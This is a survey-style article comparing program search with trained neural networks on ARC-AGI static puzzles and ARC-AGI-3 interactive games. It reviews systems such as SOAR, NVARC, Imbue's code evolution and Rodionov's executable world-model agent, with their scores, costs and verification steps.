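CompressARC's result is only partly readable. For the puzzle with the boxes, Liao and Gu found that four of the 18 blocks of numbers in z carried information. They decoded these into the positions of the dividing lines and a table that matches colours to directions. This is a substantial part of the rule, but the instructions for using the table are still in the network's weights. Liao and Gu already knew the rule, which made the numbers much easier to interpret.

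### One loop over code and weights

ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the ARC competition, called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A refinement loop repeatedly uses feedback to make a program slightly better. Some contestants refined Python code this way, and others refined instructions in plain language. Chollet and colleagues argue that test-time training, TRM and CompressARC do the same thing "in weight space rather than symbolic space".

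Much of this is true. A network's weights, together with the code that applies them, are literally a program, and both kinds of loop measure how well a candidate fits the demonstrations and use the result to improve it. The description fits TRM less well when it is answering a puzzle, because its 16 rounds then receive no feedback from outside the network.

But the claim leaves out that a program is easier for people to understand and correct than a trained network. When a Python program is revised, a person can read the changed lines and work out what they do. One step of gradient descent slightly changes nearly every trained weight, and no single change has a meaning that a person could state. Nobody could work through TRM's 336 applications of 7 million weights by hand. If a short program mishandles rows with two colours, adding one condition fixes it. To correct an adapter, someone would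 have to make new practice puzzles, retrain it, and then test what else had changed.

Passing the demonstrations is also weaker evidence that a network trained on them has learned the rule. A large set of weights can fit a few grids without capturing the rule, as a table of stored answers can. A short program has less room to do this, although it can also pass the demonstrations and fail the test.

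ARC Prize also counts a language model's written reasoning as a program in natural language. People can read the program, but a neural network has to run it, and the words do not determine the next step the way a line of Python does.

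## Programs against networks on static ARC puzzles, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have tested both programs and trained networks on ARC puzzles since 2020, but their scores come from three kinds of test set. Anyone can study the public puzzles while building a solver. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private puzzles, but it sends them to commercial models over the internet, so some may have leaked. The private puzzles stay on the machines of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Kaggle entries run without internet access, so they cannot call a commercial language model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists their computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

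### From a hand-built language to sampled Python

A program search won the first ARC contest on Kaggle in 2020. The winner, who competed as icecuber, hand-wrote a DSL of grid operations, and a brute-force search combined the operations until it found a program that reproduced the demonstrations. The search solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, and the language model GPT-3 solved none of the public puzzles when asked for the answers directly. Networks at that time kept their weights fixed after training, so they could not adapt to a puzzle with a new rule.

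In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, searched for programs in Python instead of a hand-built domain-specific language (DSL). His system used a language model to write and refine thousands of programs for each puzzle, and tested them against the puzzle's demonstrations. Python allows far more programs than a small DSL, too many to search blindly, but a language model mostly writes programs of the kind a person might write, which narrows the search much as a well-designed DSL does. The system solved 43.0% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than double the 2020 score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its cost as $40,000, which comes to $400 for each of the 100 puzzles.

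Six months later, Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% for $2,900, or $29 per puzzle. Berman's system ranked its Python functions by how well they did on the demonstrations, then had the language model improve the best ones. FunSearch works similarly, but Berman ran a new search for every puzzle. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), Berman writes that the best language models of the time scored only 18%, and that people easily reach 85%.

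### One model trained both ways

Scores from different teams are a poor comparison of programs with networks, because each team used different models, data and budgets. Li and colleagues removed most of these differences in their 2024 study of induction and transduction. They wrote Python programs that generated inputs for ARC-like puzzles and solved them, then had language models recombine these programs into several hundred thousand new puzzles. They trained two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter language model on these puzzles, one to write programs and the other to predict output grids directly.

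The version that wrote programs did better on puzzles that required exact calculation or combined several concepts, while the version that predicted grids did better on fuzzier, more perceptual puzzles, whose rules are easier to see than to state in code.

The program writer and the grid predictor each solved roughly 40% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Together they solved nearly 57%, so each solved many puzzles that the other missed. Li and colleagues combined them by trying programs first and using the grid predictor only if no program reproduced the demonstrations. Akyürek and colleagues found that the program writer still added to the score after test-time training had made the grid predictor much stronger.

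### Learning from failed programs

Most programs that a language model writes for a hard puzzle are wrong, and Greenblatt's and Berman's systems kept nothing from them after the puzzle was over. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that uses these wrong programs. SOAR alternates between searching for programs and training the language model on the results.

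SOAR can learn from a wrong program because that program is the right answer to a different puzzle. For example, the earlier program, which fills the row of the first coloured cell and then stops, fails on a puzzle in which every coloured cell should spread along its row. But if SOAR runs the program on that puzzle's inputs and records the outputs, it has a new puzzle that the program solves. SOAR trains the model on many such pairs of puzzles and programs, and also on examples of how to repair a faulty program. DreamCoder also invents practice tasks by running programs, but it uses random programs, whereas SOAR uses its attempts at real puzzles. SOAR does not need the answers to the test puzzles, so it can also practise on those puzzles before submitting its answers.

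SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The contest's organisers have reported this figure inconsistently. ARC Prize correctly describes SOAR as raising performance "up to 52%", but the technical report by Chollet and colleagues describes an improvement "by up to 52%", as if the score were the size of the gain.

SOAR did not transfer easily to ARC-AGI-2. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes working with Lewis Hemens for three months to extend it to the newer puzzles. They scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two puzzles out of 120. Trelis could only partly explain the poor result.

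### ARC-AGI-2 in 2025

Grid-predicting networks took the top places in the 2025 Kaggle contest. The winner was NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. NVIDIA reports that they fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights, generated many artificial puzzles for training, used test-time training, and added components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. The second- and third-placed teams, which scored 16.53% and 12.64%, also adapted neural networks.

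Outside Kaggle's limits, the leading systems searched for programs. Eric Pang's system uses a language model to evolve Python programs and keeps a growing library of them to guide its work on later puzzles. The library resembles DreamCoder's, except that a language model writes the programs. DreamCoder's training tasks all came from one domain, where functions could often be reused. ARC's designers gave every puzzle its own rule, so a stored program is more likely to help as a source of ideas than as a complete answer.

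For ARC-AGI-2, Berman switched from Python to a system that evolved instructions in English. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman argues that many of the newer puzzles have rules so complex that Python code for them would be unwieldy and brittle. To test a set of instructions, the system had a second language model apply them to the demonstration inputs, then compared the resulting grids with the correct ones.

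Testing English instructions takes much more computation than testing a Python function. A computer can run the function on three demonstrations in a fraction of a second and will always get the same result. English instructions need a language model to apply them to each demonstration, and the model may apply good instructions wrongly or get the right answer from bad ones. The new system also scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle, far better than Berman's Python system of 2024, but language models had improved in the meantime, so the change to English may not explain the higher score.

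Poetiq, an AI company, went back to code at the end of 2025. Its system has a commercial language model write programs, gives the model feedback, and chooses answers that several programs produce. The table compares these systems with two commercial models used alone. The costs per puzzle for Pang and Berman are the totals on ARC Prize's community leaderboard divided by 120.

| System | How it answers | Test set | Score | Cost per puzzle |
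|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | Predicts grids after test-time training | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Pang | Writes Python | Semi-private | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| Berman | Writes English instructions | Semi-private | 29.4% | $30.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reasons in words, then gives a grid | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasons in words, then gives a grid | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
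| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Writes and revises Python | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |

NVARC came within two percentage points of Pang's score at a twentieth of the cost, with a small model and no internet access. Gemini 3 Pro, released a few months after Pang's and Berman's systems, beat both without searching for programs. Poetiq then raised Gemini's score by 23 points, but at 38 times the cost.

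*Solution Summary*, by the 2025 contestant ironbar, explains the results by distinguishing two ways to adapt to a new puzzle, search and learning. All the top entries in the 2024 Kaggle contest learned, using test-time training. The top systems on the semi-private puzzles searched, either through Python programs, as Greenblatt's did, or through chains of reasoning in words, as OpenAI's o3 did. The contest rules partly explain this difference, because search works best with a strong language model and many attempts, and Kaggle's limits rule out both. A team that can use only a small model may gain more by training it on each puzzle than by searching.

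Both approaches can be cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch on one graphics card in an hour and a half. Its score on the public puzzles is close to the 43.0% that Greenblatt spent $40,000 to reach on the semi-private puzzles. AlexNot, which searches for programs without a neural network, costs less than a cent to run on all 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

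### Evolving Python with stronger models

The AI company Imbue ran the same program search with three different language models in early 2026. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports these scores on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles:

| Language model | Alone | With evolved Python | Reduction in failures | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
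| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |

The strongest model gained the fewest percentage points because it had the least room to improve. The search still removed more than half of that model's failures, a larger share than for the weaker models. So program search did not become less useful as models improved, at least across these three.

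Imbue's search begins with a program that returns the input grid unchanged. In each round it picks an earlier program, favouring high scores, and has the language model write a better one. The model describes the rule in English before writing the code. The search sometimes prompts the model for a small correction and sometimes for a completely new reading of the puzzle. In a quarter of cases the model combines ideas from three earlier programs. The search keeps a new program only if it gives a different output on at least one input, and it stops after at most 16 rounds.

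Ninety per cent of a program's score depends on how many cells it gets right in the demonstrations. Copying the input earns 0.2 on this part, and a perfect output earns 1. The row-filling program with "min" in place of "max" scores below 0.2 because it gets fewer cells right than copying does. This low score matters less here than in a blind search, because the language model does not have to reach the right program through small edits. The model receives the demonstrations and the parent program's output, with the wrong cells highlighted, and may go from copying the grid to the correct rule in one step.

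The rest of the score helps choose among programs that fit the demonstrations equally well. In one puzzle, all three demonstrations have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test grid has a yellow line that does not span the grid's full height, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line can pass every demonstration and fail both tests. Imbue therefore gives 7% of the score to a language model's judgement of how well the program would work on the test inputs, which are visible although their answers are not. The last 3% rewards short code with few fixed numbers and colours. Among programs that passed the demonstrations, Imbue found that simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right on the test, which weakly supports the MDL principle.

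Imbue also tried evolving English instructions alone, as Berman had done, but this cost much more and brought no significant improvement. Imbue used later models and a different search, so the result does not show that Berman was wrong to switch from Python to English in 2025. But Python programs later solved 95% of the public puzzles, so few of those puzzles can be too complex for Python, and the models of 2025 were probably worse at writing the code.

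The gains in Imbue's table may not come from using programs, because the search also calls the language model many times and gives it feedback, while the model alone gets neither. A fairer test would spend the same money on having the model predict grids repeatedly and taking the most common answer. The scores also cover only public puzzles, because ARC Prize had paused testing of new community systems when Imbue applied.

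### A language model used once

Imbue calls the language model in every round, whereas Dyachenko (2026), in *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2*, uses it only before the search begins. A language model with 4 billion weights writes a few dozen programs for each puzzle, and sometimes more than a hundred. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly mutates the programs and mixes parts of the best ones. This suits Kaggle's limits, since testing a short program takes much less computation than generating one with a language model.

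Random changes to Python usually break it, so Dyachenko designed a DSL in which every possible program runs without syntax errors or crashes, though a mutation can still make a program useless. Each program has 20 instructions, each with one of 41 operations and five numbers. The search runs 8,000 programs per generation for up to 200 generations, or at most about 1.6 million in all. But there are about 10^32 ways to choose the operations alone, so the search needs a good starting point.

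On the first 60 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the language model's own programs solved two and the genetic algorithm solved four more after 22 to 80 generations, for a score of 10%. When Dyachenko started the search from random programs, it solved none. But those runs used varying settings and did not properly cover all the puzzles, so they cannot show how much the language model contributed. The 10% score is lower than AlexNot's 13.33% on the full public set, but with so few puzzles, it is unclear whether a small language model gives better starting points than AlexNot's hand-written pattern-matchers.

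Dyachenko's results also show that a program can reproduce every demonstration and still fail the test. This happened on three of the nine puzzles for which the search found a program that fit. The search stops at the first such program, so other programs that fit cannot outvote a wrong one. A search that tests more than a million programs is likely to find some that fit the demonstrations but are wrong.

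### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. Four teams passed the 85% target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set for the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, nearly four times NVARC's winning score of a year earlier. Tufa Labs came second. These systems ran offline within Kaggle's limits, so they could not call the commercial models that most of the leading program searches had relied on.

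Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but does not say which teams used which method. The first phrase suggests programs and the second suggests training on each puzzle. The winning systems may have used one or both, so their scores are not yet evidence that either approach is better. The rules require winners to publish their code, so other researchers will be able to test how much each method contributed.

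A different entry gives clearer evidence of progress in training. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is well above NVARC's 2025 score, and the model is about a fiftieth the size of NVARC's.

Commercial models improved just as quickly. Imbue reports that GPT-5.2 Pro was the best model on ARC-AGI-2 at the beginning of 2026, with 54.2%. This matched Poetiq's score with Gemini 3 Pro, the best verified result weeks earlier. By late February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

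Program searches improved along with the models that wrote their programs. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq reached 75% with GPT-5.2, against 60% for the average human tester. Imbue's best score was 95.1%, and it cites 97.9% for another company, Confluence Lab, at $11.77 per puzzle. These results are on public puzzles, where scores tend to be higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.1% on them without search, so the search added much less than the final figure might suggest.

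The commercial models may also have benefited from seeing similar puzzles in training. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These are ARC's standard colour codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. The organisers concluded that the training data included a lot of ARC material. They think this helps models even on hidden puzzles, which resemble the public ones, but they do not know by how much. Programs written by the same models would also benefit, so this exposure complicates any claim about general reasoning more than it favours either networks or programs.

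### Programs that run only once

A system can solve static ARC puzzles by running code without losing accuracy. In Imbue's tests, writing programs improved every model's results, at a cost of a few dollars per puzzle. But in all the strongest code-based systems whose methods are known, a neural network wrote the programs. AlexNot, which searches without a neural network, scores far lower.

ARC scores show much less about whether the programs are any good, because they depend only on the output grid. If the invented puzzle had a test grid with only one coloured cell, the program that fills the first coloured row and stops would get full marks, although it would fail on any grid with coloured cells in two rows. Most puzzles have only one or two test grids, so many faults of this kind could go unnoticed.

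Most systems also discard each program once its puzzle is over, so nobody has to correct it when requirements change, combine it with other code or rely on it for a decision. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, by contrast, runs in Google's data centres every day, so it had to be clear enough for engineers to debug and predict. Imbue's 3% reward for simple code is meant to improve test scores, and Imbue did not measure whether people could follow the programs. Pang's library does keep programs for later puzzles, but a language model reads them rather than a person.

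## Programs as world models in interactive games

An agent playing a game can rely on its code for much longer than a solver of static puzzles can. Code that predicts what each move will do is an executable world model. The agent can run it to try out moves without making them in the game, and every real move shows whether the prediction was right.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player is given no rules or goal, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. At least two of the ten people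 who tried each game completed it on their first encounter.

The designers wanted every game to be new, and they used program length to check this. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The score compares an agent's number of actions with a person's. For each level the agent completes, it is

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

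where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, since level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. In a six-level game, an agent that completes only the first four levels scores 48% if it matches the human pace (10/21), but 12% if it takes twice as many actions. Thinking and running code cost nothing, so an agent gains by doing as much as it can inside a model.

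ARC Prize published 25 of the games and, as with the static puzzles, has a semi-private set and a private set, with 55 games in each. The hidden games are harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones. ARC Prize excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. It released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves, to show how little such scores can mean.

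### Earlier world models written as code

WorldCoder, which Kevin Ellis of DreamCoder built with two colleagues in 2024, writes a Python model of its environment from experience. It uses the model to plan and revises it whenever a new observation contradicts it. In small grid worlds, it needed far less experience than a neural network trained by trial and error. Code World Models, another 2024 project, used a language model and a tree search to write and repair Python simulators for 18 environments. Agents that planned with these simulators also needed less experience.

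In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind gave a language model the written rules of a game and some sample play, and had it turn them into a simulator. A standard search algorithm then chose moves by running the simulator. In nine of ten games, this agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. ARC-AGI-3 is harder in one respect, because it provides no written rules.

### How Rodionov's agent works

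Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A fixed script starts the game and sends Codex the same general prompts in every game. Codex begins each game with an empty workspace, so unlike DreamCoder it carries no functions from one task to the next. It then works through these steps:

1. It writes a model of the game in Python. One file computes what each action does, a second converts between the model's variables and the coloured grid, and a third plans.
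2. It checks the model against everything observed so far. A supplied program replays the recorded actions through the model and compares the resulting grids with the real ones.
3. It makes the model simpler by replacing special cases with shared rules, while still passing the check. Rodionov uses this as a practical substitute for minimum description length (MDL), and nothing actually measures the length of the code.
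4. It plans inside the model, looking for a sequence of actions that wins the level. Another program checks that the planner can still solve earlier levels.
5. It carries out the plan one action at a time. After each action, a program called the plan executor compares the real grid with the predicted one. If they differ, it stops and saves the mismatch for Codex to study, and Codex returns to the first step.

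Codex can also send actions straight to the game, so the last step depends on its following instructions.

In May 2026, the agent scored 58.12% on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and completed 15 of them. With GPT-5.4, it scored 41.29% and completed eight. The stronger language model did not always do better. In one game, the GPT-5.5 agent spent almost 1,600 actions on the first level without completing it, while the GPT-5.4 agent completed four of the six levels. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong model of the game and keeps refining it without considering alternatives. Passing the check does not prevent this, since several models can fit a short history.

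### A correction in a small game

Here is an invented game, much smaller than the real ones. The agent has four direction keys and sees this board:

```
0 0 0 0
2 3 0 7
0 0 0 0
```

It presses up and then down, and the 2 moves up one cell and back again. The agent guesses that it controls the 2 and should bring it to the 7. Its first model handles every move in the same way:

```
def step(board, down, right):       # checks at the edges left out
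    r, c = find(board, 2)
    new = copy(board)
    new[r][c] = 0
    new[r + down][c + right] = 2
    return new
```

The model reproduces both recorded moves. According to the model, pressing right three times would reach the 7, so the agent tries that. After the first press, the middle row is not what the model predicted:

```
predicted    0 2 0 7
observed     0 2 3 7
```

The plan executor stops, with two presses of the plan unused. The 3 has not disappeared, as the model predicted, but has moved one cell ahead of the 2. The agent adds a rule for pushing, just before the last line:

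```
    if board[r + down][c + right] == 3:
        new[r + 2*down][c + 2*right] = 3
```

The new model reproduces all three recorded moves and predicts that pressing right again would push the 3 on top of the 7. The agent therefore plans a route around the 7 (up, right, right, down) and completes the level in seven actions.

Without the executor, the agent would have pressed right twice more and pushed the 3 onto the 7, where it would have been stuck against the edge. Restarting the level counts as an action, and the shortest route from the start takes five more, bringing the total to 11. If a typical person needs seven actions, that mistake would lower the score from 100% to 40%.

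The corrected model can still be wrong. If two 3s were side by side, it would erase one of them when the 2 pushed them. The agent has never seen such a board, so replaying its history cannot expose this error. The agent could also have passed the check with a much worse correction, such as a rule that draws a 3 in that particular cell after the third move. The prompts to simplify are meant to remove rules like that.

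### Other entries on the community leaderboard

By mid-July 2026, Rodionov's agent had reached 99.0% on the public games. ARC Prize lists the cost as $400 on its community leaderboard. Rodionov ran the experiments on ChatGPT subscriptions, and early tests with pay-per-use access cost about five times as much as the subscription runs had suggested. Repeating the result could therefore cost considerably more than $400.

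Several other agents on the leaderboard also build explicit models. Tycho plays each game in one long conversation and can ask a separate builder to write a world model, which it then tries to prove wrong. Retrodict requires any proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent spends real actions on it. OPINE-World has one agent play while another rewrites the model and looks for cases that break it, much as in counterexample-guided synthesis. Polyphony keeps its understanding of each game in readable Python files. The teams reported all these scores themselves, on the public games:

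| System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 |
| Rodionov | 99.0% | $400 |
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| Polyphony | 19.8% | $115 |

OPINE-World and Polyphony both build a model in code, but their scores are almost 60 points apart, so a code model does not guarantee a good score. Readers cannot tell from the table how much a code model helps, because agents on the leaderboard also differ in their language models, prompts, memory and planning.

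Some high scores also depend on which attempts the team chose to count. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, which also writes each game's mechanics as a program and uses that program to plan. Schema scored 98.98% using two Claude models. The team first ran every game with Opus 4.8, then replayed games that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the higher score.

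### What the explicit model adds

The best evidence comes from *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), which compares four versions of a simplified agent. The first only has to describe the game in a text file. The second must also maintain a model and planner in code, and the third is also prompted to simplify them. The fourth adds the replay check, along with templates and helper programs. All four can run Python at any time, so the comparison tests the requirement to keep a working model rather than access to code.

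| Language model and reasoning effort | Text | Code | Code, simplified | Code, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a code model did not help by itself. Averaged over the four rows, the code version scored 49.8%, slightly less than the 51.5% for text. The version with the replay check averaged 58.3% and came first in every row. A code model therefore seems worth maintaining mainly when something tests it. However, Rodionov did not test the replay check without the templates and helper programs, so they may account for part of the gain.

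Simplifying helped in every row except the first, which is the weakest setting. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might harm an agent that did not yet have a stable model, and this result fits that expectation.

The language model and its reasoning effort made a bigger difference than the type of world model. From the top row to the bottom, the average score rose from 34% to 73%. The checked version also used between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much computation as the text version, by Rodionov's measure of tokens. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.)

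Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because each version played each game only once per setting. In one game, the checked version scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort but 86% with the same model at lower effort.

Rodionov then tested improved text and checked versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the checked version scored 98.97%, apparently the leaderboard result, and the text version scored 92.34%. At maximum effort, the checked version scored 98.77% and the text version 95.97%, and both completed all 183 levels. The text version took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and used less than a third of the checked version's computation. Rodionov concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol does not need a code model, simplification prompts or replay checks to complete the public games efficiently. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games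 became public, so its training data may have included material about them.

The checked version's workspace contained the plan executor, but none of the versions' prompts mentioned it. The comparison therefore did not test the effect of stopping at the first failed prediction, which remains unknown.

The text version keeps some of the transparency of a program, because people can read its description of the game and may find it easier to follow than code. But nobody can run the description to check whether it matches the agent's history.

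### Agents that search their own history

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also does not require a world model. The system logs every observation and action in a file that can grow to more than 300,000 lines in one game. The language model searches the log with code, for example to find every action that changed the score. Faisal reports that this work won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper track.

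With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG scored 41.2% on the public games, against 24.0% for the same agent without the log. Fox and colleagues allowed 500 actions per game, and Rodionov's May agent scored 45.1% when they rescored its runs under that limit. The four-point gap is hardly larger than the uncertainty in PRO-LONG's average. PRO-LONG used 5.8 times fewer tokens than Rodionov's agent, weighted by price.

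PRO-LONG depends heavily on being able to run code. When it could only read files, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. Adding tools for writing and editing files brought the score to 41.2%.

With Python available, PRO-LONG sometimes writes a world model without being asked. In a game where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, it wrote functions that predict each move and used them to search for routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five attempts, against an average of 34.2% without the log. In another game, with Fable 5, it replayed its recorded actions through its own simulator and corrected a rule when the boards did not match. The agent had come up with Rodionov's checking step on its own. PRO-LONG's success therefore shows only that developers may not need to require executable world models, not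 that such models are useless.

When Fox and colleagues deleted every file except the log after each call to the language model, the agent's score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%. A permanent model file therefore seems to add little if the agent has a complete record. But the agent could still see some of its earlier work in the conversation, so it did not always have to start from nothing.

The log also helped outside ARC. In NetHack, a dungeon game that can last more than 10,000 actions, agents played five games in a row. With GPT-5.6, the average best score was 24.5% for agents that kept the log from one game to the next and 13.5% for agents without it. NetHack's conventions are well known, so this tests long memory more than the discovery of rules.

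Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar system that uses Claude Opus 5. The agent wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games, or about 29 per game. These scripts record many steps of its analysis, but a reader would have to piece together its final understanding of a game from them. Rodionov's agent is at least supposed to keep that understanding in one model.

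### Results on the hidden games

The scores near 100% above, achieved on the public games, may not carry over to the hidden ones. ARC Prize tested this before the launch by hiring researchers to build harnesses (the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions). The researchers saw three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

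The Kaggle contest tests agents on the private games. Tufa Labs led it at the end of June with The Duck, which uses a language model with 27 billion weights, small enough for Kaggle's limits. As ARC Prize describes it, the system stores the state of the game in Python variables. The model writes a few lines of code, gets the result, acts and repeats. When the conversation grows too long, the system drops the oldest messages. The Duck does not have to maintain a world model, and Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made it worse. The second- and third-place systems gave a language model pictures of the board and had it choose actions without writing any code.

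Tufa Labs also won the final contest in December, with 72.56%. Faisal does not describe the winning system, which may differ from The Duck, so we can infer little from the score about whether that system needed an explicit model. The score is still impressive, given Kaggle's limits and games that were harder than the public ones.

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private games in two ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry notes from one action to the next. Its provider adapter uses features offered by the model's maker, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between actions and condense long conversations. The best models scored about 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March. Faisal gives the December figures, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* those for September:

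| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not given |

With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. Neither harness prompts models to write a world model in code, and ARC Prize gives the models no tools, although a company may run tools behind its own service.

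The adapter matters because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game repeatedly. OpenAI had pointed this out in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the higher score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is unfair to Claude because its score comes from the hidden games. Chollet accepted such general settings as long as they are open to all users and the costs are reported, but not harnesses designed for the benchmark.

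More thinking closed only part of the gap between the standard harness and the adapter. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness, and over 98% at both with the adapter. Maximum effort also cost less than medium, because the model solved the games in fewer actions.

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning. A trained network thus arrived at something much like the explicit model that Rodionov had asked Codex to write. Rodionov's model is a Python file that anyone can open, edit and test against the recorded game. Outsiders cannot check Astra's rules in the same way when it uses the adapter, because the reasoning that passes from one action to the next is in a form ARC Prize calls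 "opaque".

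## Tasks that have no cheap automatic check

In ARC's puzzles and games, a computer can quickly check whether a program fits what the solver has seen. Most human work has no such test. Chollet and colleagues give two conditions under which the AI systems of 2025 could reliably automate a task. The training data must cover enough knowledge of the subject, and the task must provide feedback that a computer can verify. Mathematics meets both conditions well, since papers and textbooks are plentiful and a computer can check a formal proof. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers now think AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. One of their examples is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

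Many everyday tasks meet the first condition but fail the second. Training data contains many summaries, but somebody has to read the original to find out whether a new summary leaves out something important. A manager may need a year to learn whether a new employee was a good choice, and never learns how the other applicants would have done. There is no agreed way to score a letter of condolence. A computer can check the letter's length, but length has little to do with how good it is.

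People can build checkers for some of these tasks, for example by collecting hundreds of cases with known answers. Chollet and colleagues describe this work as expensive and specialised, though they expect the cost to fall as engineering improves. How much AI automates therefore depends partly on how much people are willing to spend on checkers.

### Programs and networks as controllers

A policy is a rule that chooses an agent's next action from what the agent observes. It can be a program or a neural network, and researchers have compared the two in simulators. Control tasks meet the second condition only in part, because a simulator calculates a score with little compute but covers only the situations built into it.

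Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, tested programs in Karel, a grid world where an agent walks, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Their system, LEAPS, is given a reward for each task but no examples. It first trains a neural network on 35,000 random programs to turn each program into a list of numbers and back again, with similar numbers for programs that make the agent behave similarly. For a new task, LEAPS tries many lists, converts each into a program, runs it, and then searches near the lists that scored best. A small change to a list usually leads to similar behaviour, which makes the search smoother than one that edits the text of programs.

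LEAPS matched or beat the neural policies on five of six tasks. It found its programs for climbing stairs and escaping a maze on grids at most 12 cells wide. Those programs also worked perfectly on 100-by-100 grids, where the neural policies scored almost nothing.

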